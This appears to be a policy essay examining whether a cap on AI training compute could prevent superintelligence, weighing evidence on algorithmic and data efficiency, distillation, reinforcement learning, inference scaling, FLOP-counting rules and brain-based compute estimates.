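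A cap aimed only at superintelligence would provide less of this benefit than a strict one. If it permits systems like Grok 4, it has to be above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which leaves developers plenty of compute to find methods that work well at large scale. Tillman makes a similar criticism of *AI 2040*, a proposal to let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. He argues that good methods become hard to miss at that size. For example, someone who built a transformer very badly in 2026 might still find it 100 times as efficient as an LSTM.

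Scale dependence also makes the present requirement harder to estimate. Suppose a known method only halves the compute needed at the cap, but its saving grows with scale as fast as the transformer's did. In a run a thousand times larger, it would save about 28-fold. If superintelligence needs a run of that size, its compute requirement is already much lower than small experiments suggest, and nobody can check this without breaking the cap. The saving would shrink back towards twofold as the requirement approached the cap, which helps the regulator.

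Tillman also warns against assuming that future progress at constant compute will be as slow as past progress. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, there may be many more improvements to find at 10^27 FLOP than there were at 10^18.

### How companies probably measure their progress

Gundlach and colleagues studied a period in which training compute grew enormously. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year earlier. Compute grows much less over so short a period, so scale dependence distorts the comparison less.

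He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It works out that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so it calculates a saving of:

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

That measures the new algorithms at the larger 2026 scale. To find the saving at constant compute, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, then ask how much the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25, the saving is:

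(2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5

Davidson guesses that the rumoured tenfold yearly efficiency gains come from the first kind of calculation, and he expects the correction to be small. He wants to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more chips. The correction matters somewhat more to a regulator, because it compounds for as long as the cap holds. In Davidson's example, five years of progress would cut the compute needed about 400-fold at the first rate and 100-fold at the second. That fourfold difference is still small compared with the range of published estimates.

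The calculation takes the 2026 algorithms as given, although a company limited to 2025 compute might not have found all of them. Real data would be more useful than invented figures or extrapolation from tiny models. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and Tillman discuss why that data is inside AI companies and argue for making it public.

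### How much comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, which may explain most of the recent progress, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup, and he attributes the improvement almost entirely to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to evaluate models.

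Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show their reasoning. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each. He bases his argument on experience and offers little detailed evidence, but he proposes an experiment to test it. Researchers could train old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same compute each time, and see whether the design or the data makes more difference.

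In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

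When Patel and Han changed algorithms and data together, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. This compounds to about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold from multiplying the two separate savings. The yearly rate is also well below the threefold rate from Ho and colleagues. One likely reason is that the models were too small to benefit from scale-dependent improvements. The experiment also left out synthetic data, text written by experts and everything after pretraining.

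The choice of tests also affected the result. A varied collection called the Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did worse than an older collection of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because the tests consist of questions in ordinary English, so learning from code or patents helps little. Different data would probably have done better on a programming test.

For the same reason, savings from data may not apply to superintelligence. If developers improve models mainly by collecting examples of what experts can do, they will have no examples of abilities beyond human expertise. Millidge thinks that covering every human skill this way would be slow and expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could easily test changes to data. Many of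 those tests would fit under a low cap.

### Filtering helps small runs most

Much of the improvement in public data comes from filtering, in which developers discard web pages that look useless. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how the value of filtering changes with compute. They applied five filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept about 2% of the text.

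With a model of 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five filters. With 330 million parameters or more, and enough passes over the data, it beat all five. Mohri and colleagues also added web pages whose words they had put in random order, and the larger models could learn even from these, presumably because related words still appeared together. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar pattern in models that learn from images and text. Keeping only the best 10% of the data worked well in short training runs, but lost its advantage when the model had to see the same examples many times.

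Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a collection of 240 trillion. They estimate that unfiltered text could beat text selected by a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, five times the largest run that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. Filtering should therefore remain useful this decade, but it saves a smaller proportion of compute as runs grow, whereas transformers save a larger one. A low cap on training compute would limit the savings that grow with scale but leave those from filtering largely intact.

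Some changes to data instead have effects that grow with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed material on a chosen subject from the training data. The models' error on that subject then fell more slowly as compute increased, so the penalty from filtering grew with the size of the run. Adding good material on a subject might save more compute as runs get larger.

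### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes divides software progress into five parts, only some of which lower the amount of arithmetic that a cap counts.

| Source of progress | Byrnes's estimate | Effect on the FLOP needed for a given ability |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction | Less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year | Lowers it |
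| Methods for handling long texts | Probably very important, but no figure | Unclear |
| Tuning software to particular chips | Perhaps 20-fold from a crude start, then a ceiling | Almost none, because it mainly saves time and money |
| Better data, including distillation | Important, but no overall figure | Lowers it |
| New kinds of training and use, such as long reasoning | Not measurable as efficiency | Can lower it by making new abilities possible |

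As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, tuning 2.5 and better data 8. Of these, only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP count, by 40-fold or about 1.7-fold a year. The rest of the fall in cost would not help anyone stay under a cap on training compute. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

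Byrnes also doubts a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed about fourfold a year. He suspects that this figure double-counts some gains from tuning. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that it can use only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%. If engineers restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although each chip is doing no more than before the purchase. Some readers defended Amodei by saying that he meant only the current rate, which may be faster than in earlier years.

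Another reader objected that Byrnes gives algorithms too little credit, since Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few of the more than 40 improvements in recent models. As evidence, the reader cited Gopher, a model family that DeepMind trained in 2021. Gopher matched two public model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute and no obvious advantage in its algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. No controlled experiment has tested either explanation, which is a common problem with comparisons between companies.

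### Distillation and models trained before a cap

Data can also pass on the results of earlier computation, as in distillation. Microsoft's Phi models showed how much a small model could learn from carefully selected and synthetic text. In such cases developers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller student model, not the compute used to train its larger teacher.

Counting the work the teacher does for the student would change little. Writing one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 could write a trillion tokens of training data with:

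2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 7 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 2% of what DeepSeek used to train it. Most of the difference went into training the teacher, which nobody has to repeat. If a student of Grok 4 needed only 3% of its teacher's training compute, as DistilBERT did, it could come close to Grok 4's abilities with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Models trained before a cap could therefore keep supplying data after it takes effect, and anyone who already has that data can copy it. The cap would still limit how much the teachers improve, which could slow the savings from distillation. One of Byrnes's readers argued that distillation saves compute only once, when developers first adopt it, but Byrnes answered that each better teacher allows a smaller student to reach the same level.

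Distillation alone can't produce the first superintelligence, because there is no stronger model to learn from. But if a developer uses it to give a student model the abilities of today's best models using little compute, most of the permitted compute is left for further training.

The teacher can also provide better examples than it would normally produce. Byrnes mentions distilling longer thinking into shorter thinking, where the teacher works on a problem for a long time and a student learns to reach the same answer more quickly. The long thinking uses inference compute, so a cap on training compute would not cover it.

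## Reinforcement learning and compute used after pretraining

Most experiments on algorithms and data stop at the end of pretraining. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in leading models has come after that point, from training them further on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason for longer before they reply. The extra training at first added perhaps 1% to a model's total training compute, and the longer reasoning adds nothing to that total.

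Gains like these were possible at low cost before reasoning models existed. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, better prompts or a little extra training on selected examples. They measured each gain by the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. For most methods this was more than fivefold, and for some more than twentyfold. The methods usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. MIRI cites this work when it lists the limits of FLOP thresholds.

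### Learning from problems with checkable answers

In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text and has the right answer for every token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own text and learns from whether the result was good. The easiest tasks to use are those a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programs that must pass a set of tests.

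Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical reinforcement learning setup. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning and then an answer. Each attempt scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of above-average attempts and less likely to produce the text of below-average ones.

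Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, so the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the computation. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves on only some of its attempts, and they need harder ones as it improves.

The FLOP count has two parts. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. So:

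RL compute ≈ 8 × parameters × tokens written

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 2 trillion tokens during this stage:

8 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That agrees with Epoch's own figure for R1, which is a little under 20% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

### What a FLOP of reinforcement learning is worth

Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model very little information for the amount of computation it uses. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that its RL stage ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem, for a total of 46,080 attempts and about 460 million tokens. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, so grades of that kind would have given the model less than 6 kilobytes of information.

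In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The gap widens as tasks get longer, because the model has to generate more text for each reward. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimated the gap at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

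Yet RL has saved developers money. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older kinds of post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies between tests.

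RL can supply little information and still save a lot of compute, because a pretrained model has already learned a lot of mathematics and can sometimes reason its way to an answer. RL only has to make it do so reliably, and a little information can be enough if it concerns the right thing. The first FLOP of RL therefore improve the model far more than the same number added to pretraining. Later ones may improve it far less, so there is no fixed ratio for converting between RL compute and pretraining compute.

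RL also matters for superintelligence in a way that pretraining does not, because a marking program accepts any correct answer, including one that no person has found. Ord notes that RL has a record of taking systems past human level.

### How gains grow with compute

Pretraining has scaling laws that developers can use to plan a run. Khatri and colleagues looked for an equivalent in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They trained mostly on mathematics, with a model of 8 billion parameters, and tested it on problems it had not seen from the same collection. The share of attempts it got right, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

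R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share before RL, C is the compute used for RL, and A is the ceiling that the share approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the paper's best recipe, which means that three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times C_mid gives 99%, after which more RL of the same model on the same problems adds almost nothing.

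Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run lasting 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. The ceiling of 61% is also informative because the percentage levelled off far below 100%, where it would have had to stop anyway.

The performance ceiling of RL depends on the method. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts also raised it, although the model learned more slowly at first. Some recipes that did well in short runs fell behind in long ones. A bigger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. The gains from RL therefore depend on the pretraining before it.

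These experiments are far from the frontier, and most of them cover only mathematics. Khatri and colleagues also saw improvement on other tests, but they did not try to describe how far the training carries over. The curve can't be used to forecast superintelligence because it applies only to a fixed set of problems and a fixed model.

Ord estimated the returns for leading models from charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in o1's RL compute raised its score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the reasoning it did while answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. RL gave about half the gain for the same increase, so matching the second gain would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The o3 chart shows roughly the same trend, with the score on a similar exam rising from 26% to 88% over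 a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining, drawing on two earlier studies which found that a 100-fold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, then matching the 100-fold increase in pretraining compute between successive GPT generations would require a millionfold increase in RL compute.

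Most of this is based on one company's charts for one competition. Epoch AI replied that the returns to RL might be higher. The slope may also be misleading, because a model's attempts tend to get longer as training proceeds. If each step uses more compute than the last, a hundredfold increase in compute allows far fewer than a hundred times as many steps. The millionfold figure is best read as an educated guess, as Ord describes it.

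### How much compute developers use for it

DeepSeek is the main developer to have disclosed how much compute it used for reinforcement learning (RL). Khatri and colleagues report that it used 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned to reason through RL alone. That is 3.75% of the chip time used for V3, the base model. At $2 per chip-hour, the RL training would cost $200,000, compared with about $6 million for V3.

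The disclosure suggests that the earlier estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1 is too high. An H800 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 hours at full speed would give only 3.6 × 10^23. Chips run well below full speed during RL, because writing text one token at a time leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak speed for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At those RL rates, R1-Zero's RL took between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% to 2% of V3's total. R1 needed some further training, but probably not enough to account for a tenfold difference.

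Other early reasoning models used even less RL compute relative to pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage took under 1% of pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. Both had first learned from examples of reasoning written by stronger models, so these figures are weak evidence of how much RL compute a frontier model needs. OpenAI has said only that its frontier model o3 used ten times as much training compute as its predecessor o1, and it almost certainly meant RL compute.

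The step from o1 to o3 took about four months, and growth at that pace could not last. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch expected RL compute to catch up with the rest of training within a year or so and then to grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's RL compute had already reached the level of its pretraining compute. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reported a disclosure by the coding company Cursor that it had used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model.

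Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN notes that this total includes RL. If the largest RL runs had grown tenfold every four months from Epoch's figure for R1, they would have reached 6 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. RL compute must therefore have grown much more slowly, at least for most Claude models.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's 2025 releases showed that a better model does not always need a bigger training run. Each previous numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, yet it was clearly better. The improvement was about as large as Epoch AI normally sees at the frontier in a year.

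Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI got more from scaling post-training on a smaller model. Doing the same to GPT-4.5 would have required more time, more experiments, and more good problems to train on than OpenAI had, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something. AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all reused GPT-4o's base model.

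GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs. OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, but pretraining appears to have picked up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. That undercuts Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled, though the faster fall may be due to better software rather than larger runs.

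### Compute used while answering

The two main ways to use more inference compute with a reasoning model are to let it think for longer, so it can check its steps and abandon approaches that fail, and to run many copies at once. If one attempt at a problem succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts will include a success 63% of the time, and 500 attempts more than 99% of the time. Running many copies works well when a computer can recognise the right answer, as with a formal proof, and much less well when a person has to judge each attempt, as with essays.

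Copies can also divide a problem among themselves, but Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of splitting up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. It also expects developers to train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate prompts. That training would count towards a cap, but the work the agents later do together would not.

The exchange rate that Ord uses, 1,000 times the inference for 100 times the training, implies that about 32 times as much inference could make up for a tenfold cut in training. Whether this is a good deal depends on how often people use the model. Take a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 that writes 10,000 tokens to answer a question:

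2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^4 ≈ 7 × 10^14 FLOP

A thousandfold increase in reasoning raises this to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per question. Training a model with 100 times V3's compute would instead take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but only once. The extra reasoning uses less total compute until users have asked about 450 million questions. A company with a popular chatbot would reach that number quickly and should prefer the bigger training run. A laboratory with a few thousand very hard questions should prefer the extra reasoning, and someone who wants to do something dangerous may have only a few such questions.

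The exchange rate is uncertain. One of the two studies behind it, by Andy Jones in 2021, measured programs that play board games. For many combinations of model and task, more inference compute also eventually stops helping. Ord describes inference as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence, and a weaker model may never solve some problems however long it works.

That point now seems further off. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the most compute they used on any task in training from those that keep improving beyond it. The ability to keep improving is more recent, and he expects it to grow as models get better at managing long contexts and working in groups. He also expects it to make testing models for dangerous abilities much harder. A tester who spends $100 on each task may learn little about what the same model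 can do for someone who spends $100,000.

Inference capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a 4.6-fold rise over a year in the world's capacity to run AI agents, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a FLOP count does not measure.

Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that regulation by training compute threshold stops working if developers add capability mainly at the time of use. Such thresholds assume that a model's abilities are more or less settled when training ends. If they aren't, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. Ord saw some relief in the fact that a company pays for training once but for long reasoning every time, which might make the first very capable systems too expensive to run in large numbers.

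### A cap applied to GPT-4o and o1

GPT-4o and o1 come close to a controlled comparison. When Kaplan criticised pretraining loss as a basis for limits, he compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
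| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 fit the report that they share a base model. Ord cites an estimate that its pretraining took roughly 10^25 FLOP, and he supposes that RL added about 1% to the total for o1. If o1 used as much RL compute as Epoch first estimated for R1, RL added 6%. Either way, a regulator would record almost the same training compute for both models. The 15.5-point difference comes from how OpenAI used a small part of the training compute and from o1's much longer reasoning before it answers.

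GPT-4.5 had far more pretraining than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. A cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have ruled out GPT-4.5 while permitting o1 and probably o3, which both score higher. o1's score of 142.5 is not fixed either, since its competition score rises steeply with the amount of reasoning.

Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

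### What the total should include

A compute cap needs rules for counting FLOP, and the choice of rules can change the total by more than the effects they are meant to measure. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting is still ambiguous. Four of the ambiguities matter most for compute used after pretraining.

**Reused base models.** Nvidia made Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using examples that DeepSeek-R1 had written. Epoch's figures allow three totals:

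| What the rule counts | Total, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| The RL stage only | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| The RL stage and the base model | 4 × 10^25 |
| Both of these and the teacher, R1 | 4.4 × 10^25 |

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the model is legal by the narrowest rule, but its compute is 40 times the limit by the others. Not counting the base model's training would also let a developer improve one model indefinitely through a series of small runs. A sensible rule would count all the compute that went into the weights, including training by earlier owners. It would not address strong models that already exist when a cap begins, so MIRI proposes a separate limit on post-training.

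Epoch asks whether a small model's total training compute should include the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model that generated its training data. Including it adds only a tenth to the total for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, but when a large model is distilled into a small one, the teacher can account for nearly all of the total. A rule that counted the teacher's compute would be hard to enforce. Phi-4-reasoning learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose training compute is secret, and a developer may not know which model wrote a page it found on the web.

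**Generated training data.** In the RL formula above, the model uses a quarter of the compute to write attempts and the rest to learn from them. Writing takes a larger share if the developer discards most of the attempts. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions of equal length to each problem and trains only on the best. For each token of the chosen solution, writing all 100 solutions takes 200 FLOP per parameter, and training takes 6. A rule that counts only training would miss 97% of the compute. The developer can easily count the rest, since it knows how much text its model wrote, but the rule has to mention it.

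**Failed runs and experiments.** Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 chip-hours for their largest run and more than 300,000 for everything else in the study. Including experiments would bring the total closer to the compute needed to discover a method. But someone would have to decide which experiments belong to which model, and a developer that copied the finished method would have almost no experiments to declare. For a cap meant to prevent a particular model from being built, the more relevant total is the compute used in the final run and the earlier runs it built on.

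RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so the same number of chip-hours can correspond to quite different amounts of arithmetic. Inspectors who see only chips and assume pretraining speeds will overestimate the compute used in an RL run. This errs on the side of caution, but it could lead to disputes with developers who are within the limit. It may also be hard to tell from outside whether a cluster is training a model, because generating attempts for RL is much the same work as serving customers.

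### Whether total compute could become a good guide again

Reinforcement learning may have weakened the link between total compute and capability only temporarily. While RL was 1% of the total, a tenfold increase in RL raised total compute by about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later tenfold increases multiply it by nearly ten. Ord wrote in November 2025 that developers had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs, and that the next millionfold increase would take a million times the compute. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before scaling up RL became expensive.

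If he is right, big gains from training will again require big increases in total compute, which regulators will be able to see. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found suggest the same, since a developer that reaches one may have to pretrain a larger model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) takes the perspective of researchers outside the big companies and compares the resources needed for complete frontier post-training with those that put pretraining out of reach for most groups at the start of 2023.

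This is a good reason to expect training totals to rank future models better than they ranked GPT-4.5 and o1, but it is less useful for setting a cap. Reasoning methods have already lowered the compute requirement tenfold, and that saving will remain when RL at the frontier comes to require much more compute. Developers well below the frontier can still get the saving with little compute. Better recipes can also raise the ceilings, as the change in numerical precision did, and nobody has measured how quickly the large companies are making such improvements.

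The second half of Ord's argument makes it harder to use in defence of a training cap. He concludes that once RL becomes too expensive to scale, most further gains from reasoning models will have to come from more inference. A limit on training compute would then capture training more accurately, but more of the growth in capability would come from inference, which the limit doesn't cover.

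## Arguments that a new method could need far less compute

Experiments and released models provide evidence only about methods that someone has already tried. A new method could abruptly lower the compute requirement, and only theory and precedent can indicate how likely that is.

### How little a person needs to read

The main reason to expect a much better method is that people learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 330 million words. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 30,000 times as many. Even someone who took in three words a second for 32 years without sleeping would get through less than 1/3,000 of that text.

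So at least one learning method, the brain's, needs much less data, but it may not need much less computation. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood, roughly a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per word for the person, compared with 3 × 10^11 for the model. The brain does some 10,000 times as much computation per word, although much of it is for seeing, moving and other things besides language.

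People may also have built-in guidance that a model lacks. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions, which measure how badly a learner is doing, into the brain. These would train different parts of the brain to learn what the animal needs. If the proposal is right, developers who copied the brain's general learning method would still need a substitute for these cost functions.

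Steven Byrnes thinks this would be fairly easy. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", located mainly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and, in his view, starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain design to invent farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared it for.

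This is a good argument that general intelligence does not need a long list of special-purpose programs. But a short description can still be very hard to find. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex after decades of work, and that simulations based on them have no practical use.

### Yudkowsky's case against a fixed number

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain provides almost no information about how much computation AI needs. The essay is an imaginary debate with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's report.

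His central claim is that the hardware needed for AGI depends on how much its builders know. To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how much computing power will be available, how fast knowledge of AI will grow, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. In 1988, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, and that matching the brain's computing power would lead to human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

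Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in different ways. He argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that predicting AGI's arrival from the brain's computation seems reasonable only because people don't know how a brain uses computation or how a future AGI would.

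Cotra included a rate of algorithmic progress to allow for better methods. Yudkowsky replied that her slow, steady rate gives absurd results when applied to the past. For example, it implies that researchers could have matched GPT-2 with only pre-2017 methods and about twice the compute. Later experiments support him on this. If the lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models hold at 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's scale, an LSTM would need more than a thousand times as much compute as a transformer.

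Yudkowsky also expected such forecasts to err mostly by overestimating the compute needed. Researchers rarely forget a good method, so the least compute known to be enough for a task tends to fall. His example of a new technique was mixture of experts, though he said he did not really expect it to succeed. DeepSeek-V3 uses that design, and several studies have since found that it saves a lot of compute. Yudkowsky was therefore right that some new technique would reduce the compute needed and that nobody could be sure which. But mixture of experts was one more improvement to language models, and Cotra's rate of progress was meant to cover such improvements, even if she set it too low.

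The argument is stronger against using a brain-based number as a best guess than against using it as an upper bound. In a discussion that Alexander (2022) collected in *Biological Anchors*, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that if biology uses a poor algorithm, AI should match it with less compute than the brain uses. This reasoning assumes that researchers quickly find the best algorithm for the compute they have, and that performance rises smoothly with compute even when the algorithms are very different. Kosoy found the second assumption suspicious. Even if the upper bound holds, a regulator setting a cap needs a lower bound.

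### Byrnes's numbers

*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (Byrnes, 2021) assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people could understand it although nobody does yet, and that someone will eventually work it out. On those assumptions, Byrnes thought it "plausible", meaning a probability above roughly 25%, that training a transformative model from scratch with such an algorithm would cost less than $10 million, which was about the price of 10^24 FLOP in 2019.

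Cotra had raised this lifetime figure a thousandfold, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes objected that this counts the inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's estimate of how many FLOP a computer would need to do the brain's work already includes it.

Byrnes thinks the adjustment should be downwards. Suppose 30 neurons in a ring produce a steady rhythm. A computer could simulate every neuron and connection, or it could calculate a sine wave with one line of code. Video game emulators show how large the difference can be. Byrnes mentions a programmer who struggled to emulate a 3-megahertz Super Nintendo perfectly on a 3-gigahertz computer, although imperfect but good enough emulators had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

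Cotra argues that some company would already have built a transformative model if so little compute were enough. Byrnes answers that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes put the chance at 75% that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. This assumes that someone already knows how to build it and has spent a few years making it efficient. He estimated that the brain sends at most 10^14 signals across its synapses each second, and that 1 FLOP per signal is enough, where Carlsmith had allowed up to 100. He then took off a further factor of perhaps 100 for programming the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. Hence:

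10^14 signals per second × 1 FLOP / 100 = 10^12 FLOP per second

Over a childhood and early adulthood of 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^21 FLOP. Byrnes's 2025 estimate is similar. He guessed that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AGI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. DeepMind trained Chinchilla that year with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 6 × 10^20.

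An RTX 4090 does somewhat more than 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so it could finish a 10^21 FLOP training run in under four months. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit a run a thousand times larger. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train superintelligence.

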